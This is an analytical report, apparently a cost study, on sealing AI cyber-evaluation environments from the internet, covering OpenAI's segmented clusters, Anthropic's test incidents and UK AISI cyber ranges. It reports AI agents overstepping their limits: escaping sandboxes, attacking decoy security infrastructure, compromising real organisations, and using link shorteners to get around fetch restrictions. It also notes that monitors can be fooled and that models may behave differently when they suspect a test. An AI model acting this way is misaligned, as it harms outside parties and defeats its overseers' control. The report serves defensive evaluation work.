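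An average overhead of 20% may be too low an estimate for dangerous-capability tests. A hacking test is likely to set off more alarms than ordinary coding, because the agent is supposed to attack systems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the classifiers add 5% to the computing for every run, and each investigation uses five times as much computing as the run it examines. If 3% of runs lead to an investigation, the overhead is 0.05 + 0.03 × 5, or 20%, and it rises to 55% if 10% of runs do.

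Monitoring also needs people on call. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. If a false alarm stopped a run on 10,000 accelerators for two hours, the idle time would cost $60,000 at the assumed $3 an hour. By November, OpenAI had made stopping much faster. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system that halts a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Automatic stops limit the damage an agent can do, but they give staff no time to dismiss a false alarm before the job halts.

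OpenAI describes the engineering cost only with the phrase "great cost and delays", which also covers the lost research time. Assuming 100 engineers worked for three months at $500,000 a year each, they would have cost $12.5 million. The real team could have been several times larger and still cost less than the idle fleet in the example.

The company's spending on testing the boundary is easier to estimate. It told teams of its strongest models, including a then-unreleased version of Astra specialised in hacking, to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Constantin reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. If that means 200 to 900 billion, it would have cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million at the earlier list-price estimate of $3.65 per million tokens for Astra. The same number of tokens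 would cover 11 to 50 full passes of the hacking exercises at the 50-million-token limit.

This is less of a burden than a pause, and the attacks found flaws. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) lists repairs that OpenAI contributed to the Linux kernel and to three open-source projects for isolating software. Other organisations that build sandboxes from the same parts get those repairs free. But a later model may break through a boundary that an earlier one couldn't, and OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. A developer therefore has to repeat the attacks as its models improve, and in August OpenAI said it was investing in automation to run such tests continuously.

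The results also make it harder to justify cutting monitoring to save money. After the microVM escapes, OpenAI offered the reassurance that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, so its confidence in the boundary depends partly on those monitors. A developer that copied the network design without the monitoring would save the 20% but would not have the system that OpenAI tested.

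### What a stored web can test

Until recently, staff at AI laboratories called it almost unworkable to cut AI development off from the internet, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026). OpenAI partly got around the problem by saving a large number of real web pages and building a search index over them (虎嗅网, *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话*, 2026). A model can search and browse this collection, run code and operate a computer, but it can use only the files and services that the task's permissions allow. The cluster's remaining outside links carry performance measurements, logs and identity checks.

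A stored web has advantages for testing how well agents find and combine information. Every checkpoint is tested on the same pages, so a change in score reflects the model rather than a redesigned website or a server outage. Testers can leave out pages that give away the answers. They can also plant a page with hidden malicious instructions to see whether the agent obeys, without putting it where the public might find it.

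Many hacking tests need little from the web, because testers can install the target software inside the boundary. They can also study escape attempts there. After the July incident, OpenAI simulated very hard hacking tasks and added decoys that let an agent attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But by the rule of three, 100 tests without an attempt would rule out only rates above about 3%. An agent might also behave better because it has noticed that its surroundings are artificial, and a web with no news after a certain date is one clue.

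A stored page contains what a server sent on one occasion but not the program behind it, so an agent can read a shop's catalogue but can't place an order or open an account. It also can't exchange messages with a stranger or adapt when a website detects and blocks it. Those abilities matter in tests of whether an agent could acquire money or computing power on its own. Testers can fill some of the gaps with working replicas of websites, as WebArena, an older benchmark that 虎嗅网 mentions as a precedent, does for several kinds of site. But each replica covers only one site and needs software, invented users and maintenance.

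Missing pages cause a less obvious loss by making some tasks impossible. If a task requires *k* particular pages and the collection holds each with independent probability *q*, the chance that it holds all of them is *q*^*k*. With *q* at 99%, a task that needs ten pages is possible 90% of the time, but one that needs 50 is possible only 61% of the time. An agent that would solve 60% of the 50-page tasks on the live web could solve only about 36% of them offline. The formula overstates the loss for ordinary research questions, because an agent can often find the same fact on another page. It fits better when the agent needs one particular file, such as a specific version of a software package.

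Testers can reduce the problem by solving each task themselves and saving every page they use, but this only guarantees the pages needed for their own route. An agent that finds a cleverer route may fail because pages are missing, and its score then won't show the kind of unexpected ability that a safety test should reveal. A low token budget can hide ability in a similar way, and when both limits apply, a developer may not be able to tell which one stopped the agent.

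Offline scores can also be too high, because a small, clean collection has fewer misleading pages for the agent to sort through and no sites that reject automated visitors. Finding the size of the error, and even its direction, requires running the same agent on the same tasks with live access and with the copy. Neither Constantin nor Kitson reports such scores for OpenAI's system.

The experiment would not be expensive. If the two settings give different results on a share *d* of tasks, and the true gap between the scores is *g*, a tester needs roughly 7.84 × *d*/*g*² tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the standard 5% test. When a fifth of the tasks come out differently, detecting a gap of five percentage points takes about 630 tasks, each run once in each setting, or 1,260 runs. At $20 per run, that costs about $25,000. Detecting a gap of ten points would take only about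 160 tasks.

Measuring how much an unreleased model loses without the live web is difficult because the developer would have to reconnect the model to it. OpenAI could use a released model instead, with its safeguards on in both settings, because customers' agents already browse the live web. This would show reasonably well how good the offline copy of the web is. It would show less well how much a more capable successor would lose, because that model may attempt longer tasks and look for pages that nobody thought to save.

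A stored copy of the web also has to be kept current. OpenAI had the same problem with a fixed set of hacking tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. The company built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An isolated cluster needs a steady supply of new test material. A billion pages at an assumed 100 kilobytes each come to 100 terabytes, which would take about nine days to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A segmented cluster can spread that traffic over time and fetch only the pages that have changed. Behind an air gap, each update would have to wait for a physical transfer, and the tests would run on an older copy of the web until it arrived.

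## Anthropic and its outside evaluators: sealing test environments run by others

OpenAI was rebuilding clusters that it ran itself, whereas Anthropic's trouble in 2026 came from test environments that another company had built. Anthropic and that company both wrongly believed the environments were offline. Closing the connection took little work compared with OpenAI's rebuild. Proving that such connections stay closed takes more work, because it has to be repeated for each evaluation, often by a small organisation with a few days to finish its tests.

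### A connection nobody had checked

Anthropic began reviewing its past hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which an agent got into the systems of real organisations. All six runs involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests and helps AI developers run them. The prompts told the agent that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because the models hadn't broken out of anything.

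In August, Anthropic found a batch of connected runs that its first search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, from January, which also happened in an environment from the same partner. This brought the total to seven runs. Open connections had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months.

Spending more on isolation does not contain an agent while the test environment still has an open route to the internet. These tests already ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from Anthropic's sensitive systems and customer data. That separation protected Anthropic but not anyone else on the internet, and a more expensive building or a stronger virtual machine would not have changed this. Testers also have no grounds for relying on a seal they haven't checked, even though it may hold.

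Relying on a seal that may not hold can be worse than knowing that the connection is open. Anthropic made two choices that make sense only inside a sealed environment. It ran these models without the safeguards on its released products, which it says would have blocked the behavior, and it told them that everything they saw was simulated.

Testing the seal directly takes much less work than looking for signs of failure in what agents do. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 1% sample would have about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance would require reviewing 39% of the transcripts. A script that tries to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox would have found a direct connection in seconds. Anthropic also could not have relied on complaints, since the two affected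 organisations it first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

### What evaluators now have to do

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox connects only to the model, and the evaluator checks this configuration before every evaluation. The model then looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to break out. People closely supervise these attempts, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial takes place offline, ideally inside a second sandbox.

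Evaluators should also confirm that each task can be solved and state in the prompt which systems are in scope. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, and should end the run and alert a person if the agent goes out of scope.

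Anthropic gives no prices for any of this, but the work divides fairly clearly into one-off and recurring costs.

| Practice | Paid once | Paid repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| No internet, one link to the model | Building the sandbox and a relay that holds the access keys | Copying in the files that new tasks need |
| Configuration check | Writing an automated check | A short check before every evaluation |
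| Trial escapes | Building the second sandbox | Tokens and supervision for each new model |
| Solvable tasks | Solving each task and saving the solution | Replaying the solution when the environment changes |
| Live monitoring | Building and tuning the monitor | Computing for every run, and staff to answer alerts |

A single check at the start isn't enough, because environments change. If each week's changes to software and network settings had a 1% chance of opening a route out (an assumed figure), the chance of at least one opening in a year would be 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. Configuration errors seem to be common. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside. In April, the company had also frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments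 for problems including misconfiguration.

Trial escapes are probably the most expensive check. Suppose the model makes 20 attempts of 50 million tokens each while one person supervises for 16 hours, and the configuration check takes another hour. At $150 an hour for staff and the earlier $3.65 per million tokens, the two checks cost $6,200. If live monitoring also adds 20% to the model's cost, as at OpenAI, the total for a full pass of the 71 hacking exercises roughly triples with the small token budget, from $3,200 to about $10,000, and rises about 30% with the large one, from $65,000 to about $84,000.

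Continuous evaluation raises the cost. Anthropic wants the model being tested to attempt the escape, so every new checkpoint needs its own trial. Repeating the checks for weekly checkpoints would cost about $320,000 a year. A developer could instead run only the automated configuration check on every checkpoint and, as with full passes, save the escape trial for when a cheap test shows a jump in hacking ability.

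The requirement that tasks be solvable helps contain agents. Anthropic has found that agents whose target is offline, or whose task is impossible, often look for another way to finish. A tester who seals an environment without repairing the tasks that needed the internet therefore gives the agent more reason to try to break out, so the cost of isolation should include those repairs. If a specialist needed four hours on average to solve each of the 71 exercises, at $150 an hour, the initial check that they are solvable would cost about $43,000.

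Monitoring is simpler in a sealed environment. If only one connection is permitted, an ordinary network rule can flag any attempt to open another, without a language model. With live access, the monitor has to classify each of thousands of connections as legitimate or not. A sealed test can still produce false alarms, because a hacking agent is supposed to probe its surroundings. If those alarms end the most aggressive runs, the test will understate what the model can do.

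### Pauses, engineers and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. By August 31 it had restarted both internal and external ones under the new practices, so neither pause lasted more than 39 days, and the company describes the internal one as brief. A developer that tests weekly would miss five or six rounds of testing in a 39-day pause. It would spend less on tokens, but any checkpoints produced during the pause would go untested unless someone returned to them later.

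Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still paused pending manual review or a better classifier. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company wanted time to deploy live monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Anthropic hasn't published how many accelerators were involved, so the cost of the pause can't be estimated even as roughly as OpenAI's.

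Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of an earlier effort. That effort began in early April, more than three months before the review, when Anthropic's security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

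If the engineers were away for two to three months, at the $500,000 a year assumed for OpenAI's staff, their time cost between $12.5 million and $19 million, not counting the delayed products. Much of the work protected model weights and customer data, so that sum should not be treated as the price of isolated testing. Anthropic admits that it missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Despite the company's heavy spending on security, a partner's test environment still had an open connection.

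After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including RL runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The two-stage design cost much less than reading every transcript in the same detail. If Claude read 50,000 tokens of each flagged transcript at $1 to $5 per million tokens (both figures are assumptions), the second stage cost between $0.5 million and $2.3 million. Reading all 481 million transcripts that way would have cost $24 million to $120 million. Even the second stage alone cost much more than checking a sandbox's connections before a test, and the search could only find harm that had already happened.

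### Ending live access in October

The August practices allowed exceptions. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needed the internet, Anthropic would work with the evaluator to check whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of scope. Deliberately allowing internet access also carries risk, as UK AISI had found in an incident it reported in August.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less serious behavior, such as submitting a form on a real website without permission and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. The company considered the impact minimal. It had already disconnected some of its highest-risk hacking tests from the internet, and according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*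 (2026), in October it extended the cut-off to all internal evaluations. The cut-off is to last until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring can stop such behavior.

This affects more than hacking tests. Evaluations of web research or online shopping now need a stored or simulated web, or must be postponed. An agent can use a permitted service to get around a restriction, as in the link-shortening case, which may be why Anthropic did more than restrict what its tools could fetch.

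Lifting the ban requires evidence of how rarely the monitors miss violations. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 takes about 300 staged violations without a miss. At up to $183 each, these would cost at most $55,000. A bigger problem than the cost is that staged violations may not resemble what the next model does. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behavior. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried the company most, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

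### Small evaluators and short windows

Outside evaluators have to fit the new checks into very limited access. Axios reports that, besides working in shorter test windows, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the connection's rate limit stops them from running large evaluations before release. An evaluator with five days of access and 600 million tokens a day, for example, would have enough for 60 runs of 50 million tokens each. The 20 trial escapes would take a third of those runs. A full pass of 355 runs of the same size would need about 30 days, even without the trials.

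Evaluators can do some of the preparation before their access period begins by attacking their sandbox with a public model, leaving only a short trial for the new one. Developers could help more, at little expense, by giving evaluators a separate token allowance for safety checks or by starting the access period after the checks are done. Evaluators are poorly placed to insist on either because companies grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' good side.

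Test material can cost more than running the tests. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At that price, twenty flaws, the number of disclosed flaws in OpenAI's new test set, would cost $1 million to $2 million, which would pay for 15 to 30 full passes at the large token budget.

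One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. A default of no internet access rules that out. An evaluator could copy open-source software into the sandbox and let the model search it for flaws, but nobody can confirm in advance that a task is solvable if solving it requires finding an undiscovered flaw.

Evaluators must also defend against ordinary attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March someone stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without cyber safeguards would have been far more serious.

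Security staff and tools cost about the same however much testing an organisation does. If two security engineers and their tools cost $600,000 a year, an evaluator that runs six evaluations a year would pay $100,000 for each. A developer that runs one every week would pay about $11,500 for each.

### One shared site or many separate ones

A shared facility would spread those fixed costs. Ten evaluators paying $600,000 each spend $6 million a year. The facility could cost half that and still have five times the security budget of any one evaluator. It would also need few accelerators, because only the half of each test that runs the tools would have to move there.

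Another reason sharing helps containment is that it gives agents fewer chances to get out. If ten separate sites each have a 5% chance of leaving a route open in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%, compared with 5% for one equally reliable shared site. A failure at the shared site would expose everyone's tests, so the expected share of exposed tests is 5% in both cases. Reducing the number of failures still matters because a single escaped agent can do real damage.

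Anthropic's experience also weakens the argument that using separate sites lets testing continue when one fails. All four incidents happened in one partner's environments, yet Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, not just those run by that partner.

The better argument for using many evaluators is that they improve the tests. Anthropic uses outside partners partly because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone, and UK AISI sees "immense and compound value" in approaching the same risks from several angles. The institute adds that state-backed evaluators can draw on national security expertise. Independent evaluators also help expose mistakes. While assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an outside investigation, Anthropic found the connected runs that its first search had missed.

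Evaluators could keep these advantages while sharing only an isolated test site. The site would supply the servers, the link to the model, the escape trials and the monitoring, and each evaluator would bring its own tasks and draw its own conclusions. Who runs the site would matter a lot, because a developer that hosted it might see the tasks and could train later models on them, deliberately or not. Secure enclaves may eventually reduce that risk.

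Key AI companies have committed to outside access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make that access useful. METR's agreement with Anthropic is fairly generous by current standards. It initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. But METR negotiated it to investigate incidents that had already happened. Evaluators trying to prevent future incidents may still get five days with the model and a shared connection. A common site would do little for them unless developers also gave them more time.

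## Cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute and the US military

A shared, isolated site for testing agents would resemble a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attack and defence. The US military has run ranges for years, mainly to train people and test its own equipment. UK AISI builds them for AI agents. On its hardest network, the median successful attempt by the best model tested cost $168 in model use, but the network took five months to build. An event for human teams probably costs thousands of times more than one automated attempt, and most of the difference comes from people and custom design rather than isolation.

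### How a range is built

The hacking exercises priced earlier are much simpler than a range. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the institute's methods, describes a typical exercise as at most a handful of containers on a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other. An agent can learn most of what there is to know about such a network from a quick scan. In a range, firewalls divide the machines into groups, so an agent has to take over one machine to reach the next. Some machines run Windows and others Linux, as in a real company. A document on one machine may describe another part of the network, and some leads are useless.

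A range may also require the agent to do more than find a hidden string, such as copy data out without setting off an alarm, or interfere with industrial equipment. Range builders can emulate the equipment's controller in software to avoid putting a real machine at risk.

The UK AI Security Institute builds its ranges on powerful physical servers that run a hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines, so the whole simulated network exists inside the servers. Ghanem says this gives the builders control over every connection and lets them run unpatched commercial software fairly safely. The institute also considered containers with added network rules, but decided against them because they would not easily run Windows or realistic defensive monitoring.

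This design suits isolation. The targets are all inside the boundary, and in the institute's ranges the attacker is assumed to have already got into the network, so an agent doesn't need to start by sending a deceptive email to someone outside. If the testers install its hacking tools in advance, the only outside connection it needs is the one to the model.

Designing a convincing network takes much more work than connecting the servers. Software can assemble ranges from a stock of known weaknesses, but Ghanem says the results tend to lack a coherent trail of clues across the network. Ranges made for training people often guide the player too much, steering them towards one weakness and leaving out the aimless searching that a real attack involves. Ghanem also suspects that few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

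Buying a range can save some of this work. The security company SpecterOps, which has helped the institute build its ranges, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, it can also host them and run several copies at once. A customer that uses this hosting relies on another company's network settings, as Anthropic did with Irregular, so it would still need to run its own tests of the range's isolation.

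### Resetting the network between runs

Once a range works, its builders can save a snapshot, which records the state of every virtual machine. After a run, they discard the changed machines and start again from the snapshot. They can also keep written instructions for creating each machine, which lets them rebuild the range on other servers or correct an error in every copy.

Without a reset, one run can affect the next. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on another model's progress against the same system, which saved it time and money. In an evaluation, this would make the later model look more capable than it is. It would also mean that the runs were not independent, as the rule of three and most other statistics used on test results require.

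The reset has to include the machine the agent attacks from, since it may hold stolen passwords or notes. Live internet access makes a complete reset impossible, because an agent can leave a file or an account on an outside website, where restoring the range's machines won't remove it.

Copies of a range take much less storage if they share the original data and store only what changes. Suppose a range has 20 virtual machines with 40 gigabytes of data each, or 800 gigabytes in total. Twelve full copies would take 9.6 terabytes. If the copies share the original and each machine changes 2 gigabytes during a run, the original and all 12 sets of changes would take about 1.3 terabytes.

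Memory limits the number of copies more than storage does. If each machine needs 8 gigabytes of memory, one copy needs 160, and a server with a terabyte can run six. At an assumed $5 an hour for the server, a 15.4-hour run costs about $13 when the server is full and $77 when it runs only one copy. Both figures are far more than the 20 cents assumed earlier for a small sandbox, but less than the cost of model use in a $168 run.

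Ranges suit repeated tests of AI agents better than repeated tests of people, because the tester can reset the agent as well as the network. A person who has broken into a network remembers the route, so a second attempt measures something different. An AI agent starts each new run without the old transcript, and its model's weights don't change during a test. But a later checkpoint trained on transcripts from the range may have learned the route, so anyone who tests successive checkpoints on one range needs to keep its transcripts out of the training data.

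### Attempts and their cost

UK AISI's published range results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are based on ten attempts per model. Its range *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute counts how many steps an agent completes, so a failed attempt still gives some information. *Cooling Tower* was the harder of its two ranges at the time.

Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers deliberately planted no way in, unlike in *The Last Ones*. The figures for the two Astra models come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

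| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Last Ones* | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| *The Last Ones* | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| *Cooling Tower* | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
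| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At each model's median price per run, all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs would cost about $2,000, and the 11 finished GPT-6 Astra runs about $4,700. These totals are approximate, because a median can differ from an average, and they exclude servers and staff.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours total about 185 hours, but four days have only 96. If all the runs took place in that window, the institute must have run at least two copies of the range for much of the time. GPT-6 Astra's runs total about 470 hours, which would take almost 20 days on a single copy. An outside evaluator with only days of access to a model needs parallel copies of the range to finish in time.

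In April, the institute allowed 100 million tokens for each range attempt. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, by Crosley, discusses an estimate of $12,500 for an attempt by Mythos Preview. That figure applies the model's output price of $125 per million to every token. Most tokens in an agentic evaluation are input, and applying the input price of $25 per million to all of them would give $2,500, before any saving from caching. Crosley notes that in July the institute published a measured cost of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run with a Claude Opus model. Caching doesn't account for the whole gap, because Opus is a different model from Mythos.

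Shorter exercises cost less. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, covers models released up to November 2025. Runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's own tests allowed 1,000 turns and cost from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At $10 per run, the 355 runs in a full pass of the 71 exercises would cost $3,550, far below the maximum of $65,000 calculated earlier for a newer model.

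Because failed attempts also cost money, the institute and Irregular suggest dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $85 each and three succeed, each success costs about $283. This figure helps judge what an attack would cost a criminal, but a tester's budget has to cover all ten attempts.

Frequent testing on ranges is affordable at these prices. Ten attempts a week on each of two ranges, at $85 per attempt, would cost about $88,000 a year. Twelve attempts a week on Zero Energy, at $168 per attempt, would cost about $105,000 a year. Both figures assume that the price per attempt stays the same for new checkpoints. It may not, because a model that cannot solve the range will tend to use its full token allowance.

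Ten attempts give only a rough measure of ability. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as six successes to three would appear by chance about 37% of the time. Perfect scores are easier to interpret, since 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above 78%. To detect smaller changes between checkpoints, a developer can also compare the number of steps completed and the time taken.

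A later checkpoint of the same model has already changed the institute's estimate of what AI can do. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *Cooling Tower*. The institute would have missed this if it had tested each named model only once.

### Five months of building

Constantin's $168 figure doesn't include the five months the institute spent designing, building and securing Zero Energy with SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, also reviewed the design. If five people worked full-time for those five months, at 160 hours a month and the $150 an hour assumed earlier, their time cost $600,000. The actual team could have been much larger or smaller.

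How much this adds to each attempt depends on how often testers reuse the range:

cost per attempt = design cost / number of attempts + model use + servers

The $600,000 design cost comes to about $26,000 for each of the 23 successful Astra runs, or about $960 per attempt at 12 attempts a week for a year. The institute would need about 3,600 attempts to bring it below $168 per attempt, so reuse saves more money than cheaper tokens would.

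The institute also can't reuse a range indefinitely, because models are improving so quickly. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute tested them on it, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once every run succeeds, the range can't measure how much further a model's abilities go. If the institute needed a new range of this kind every six months, the assumed team would cost $1.2 million a year, more than ten times the cost of the model use in the weekly schedule.

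A solved range can still be used to compare models' speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both always succeeded, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long and cost less than half as much. A developer could also use an old range as a cheap check on each checkpoint, since an unexpected failure might reveal a fault in the test or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

RAND warns that ranges of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too easy, and recommends environments with active defenders. Zero Energy had no defenders. Two people defending the network throughout a 15.4-hour run at $150 an hour each would add $4,620, about 27 times the cost of the attacking model. An AI defender that used as many tokens as the attacker would add only $168. Human defenders would also make the runs less repeatable, because they learn from each attack.

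Errors are also easier to fix in an automated test. A setup error in Zero Energy gave the agents more access at the start than the designers intended. Making a corrected copy would take time, and repeating all 12 runs on it would cost about $2,000 in model use. Repeating a human exercise would require bringing everyone back, and the participants would already know the network.

### Resources, internet access and a nine-week pause

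UK AISI is well funded for an outside evaluator. The government set up its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It also promised the institute priority access to national AI supercomputers, including Bristol's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 accelerators. At the earlier assumption of $3 an hour per accelerator, that many would cost about $390,000 a day, although the institute shares the machine with other researchers.

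The main problem in isolating these tests is access to model weights, which national supercomputers don't provide. The institute can download models with public weights and run them on government machines, but it normally reaches the strongest American models through a connection to the developer. Putting the whole test behind an air gap would require the developer to hand over its model weights or run the test at its own site.

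AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute already tightly limited network access in all its other evaluations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation could resume, about nine weeks after the related tests had stopped.

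During the pause, several of the institute's teams tightened network controls, added live monitoring of each run, and reviewed the test design. If 20 people worked on this full time for all nine weeks at $150 an hour, the work would have cost about $1.1 million, enough to pay for more than 6,000 attempts at $168 each. A tester on a weekly schedule would also have missed about nine rounds.

The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access. A range with finer controls can let an agent download tools from approved addresses while blocking everything else. Such a range is a segmented cluster and is not air-gapped. Testers using an air-gapped range would have to store the tools locally.

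### Wiping equipment on military ranges

The US military has more experience of moving equipment between tests with different security requirements. Its research agency, DARPA, developed the original National Cyber Range. The Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office that oversees test facilities, took over the range in 2012, and it has since grown into a complex with several sites. Weapons programmes use it to look for weaknesses in their systems, and military teams use it to train and rehearse.

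The National Cyber Range can host several events at once at different classification levels by giving each event its own separated share of the equipment. After an event, staff must wipe that equipment and restore it to a known clean state before another event uses it, even if the earlier event involved malicious software that nobody fully understands.

Resetting a virtual machine from a snapshot restores its simulated disks, but secret data may remain on the physical drives, and malicious software may have changed a server's firmware. Wiping may therefore require staff to erase the drives, reload the firmware and network settings, and check the results. NIST guidance distinguishes clearing, which prevents recovery with ordinary commands, from purging, which also prevents recovery in a laboratory. For the most sensitive data, an organisation may destroy the drive instead.

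Overwriting a 10-terabyte drive at 200 megabytes per second takes about 14 hours. Staff can overwrite many drives at once, so wiping a room full of servers needn't take much longer than wiping one drive. Encrypted drives can be faster to wipe, because destroying the key makes the data unreadable if the drive encrypted everything and no copy of the key survives. Checking the firmware and network equipment still takes time.

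Frequent wiping would make automated testing inefficient. If each wipe and its checks took 48 hours, equipment wiped after every 15.4-hour run would be in use only 24% of the time. Wiping once after 12 consecutive runs would raise that to 79%. Testers can restore snapshots between ordinary runs and physically wipe the equipment only when the classification level changes or they suspect an escape from a virtual machine.

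The Persistent Cyber Training Environment is designed for more regular use. The Army manages it on behalf of US Cyber Command, which is responsible for military operations in computer networks. Teams log in from their own bases and can reuse existing scenarios. This saves travel and some design work, but a training session still takes up the time of everyone involved.

### A human event and an automated attempt compared

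These assumed figures illustrate the cost of a military-style event. Ten people prepare a custom network for 12 weeks, then 50 people use it for a 40-hour week, and each person costs $150 an hour. The event needs 100 servers at $5 an hour, which stand idle for two days while three technicians spend 16 hours each wiping and checking them.

| Item | Assumed cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Design and preparation | $720,000 | Custom network |
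| Participants' time | $300,000 | Human participants |
| Servers during a five-day event | $60,000 | Any test of this size |
| Technicians who wipe the servers | $7,200 | Isolation |
| Idle servers during the wipe | $24,000 | Isolation |
| Total | about $1.1 million | |

The event costs about 6,600 times as much as the $168 attempt, but the $168 excludes the cost of designing the range for the agent. With that cost spread over a year of weekly tests on a full server, an automated attempt costs about $1,140, and the event costs roughly 1,000 times as much. Unlike an automated attempt, an event also trains 50 people and may test a weapon system that exists nowhere else.

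Wiping accounts for less than 3% of the total cost. Even if it took five times as much labour and idle time, the event would cost only about 11% more. Reusing the same network design for ten groups in turn would cut the cost per event from $1.1 million to about $463,000, and participants' time would then be the largest item.

Isolation may add more to the cost of staff than to the cost of wiping equipment. People at a classified site need security clearances, and the site needs official approval. If these requirements raised the cost of all staff time by 30%, the event would cost about $308,000 more, roughly ten times the cost of the wiping. The increase would especially affect a custom event, which needs many hours of skilled work. An automated range would be less affected once it was built.

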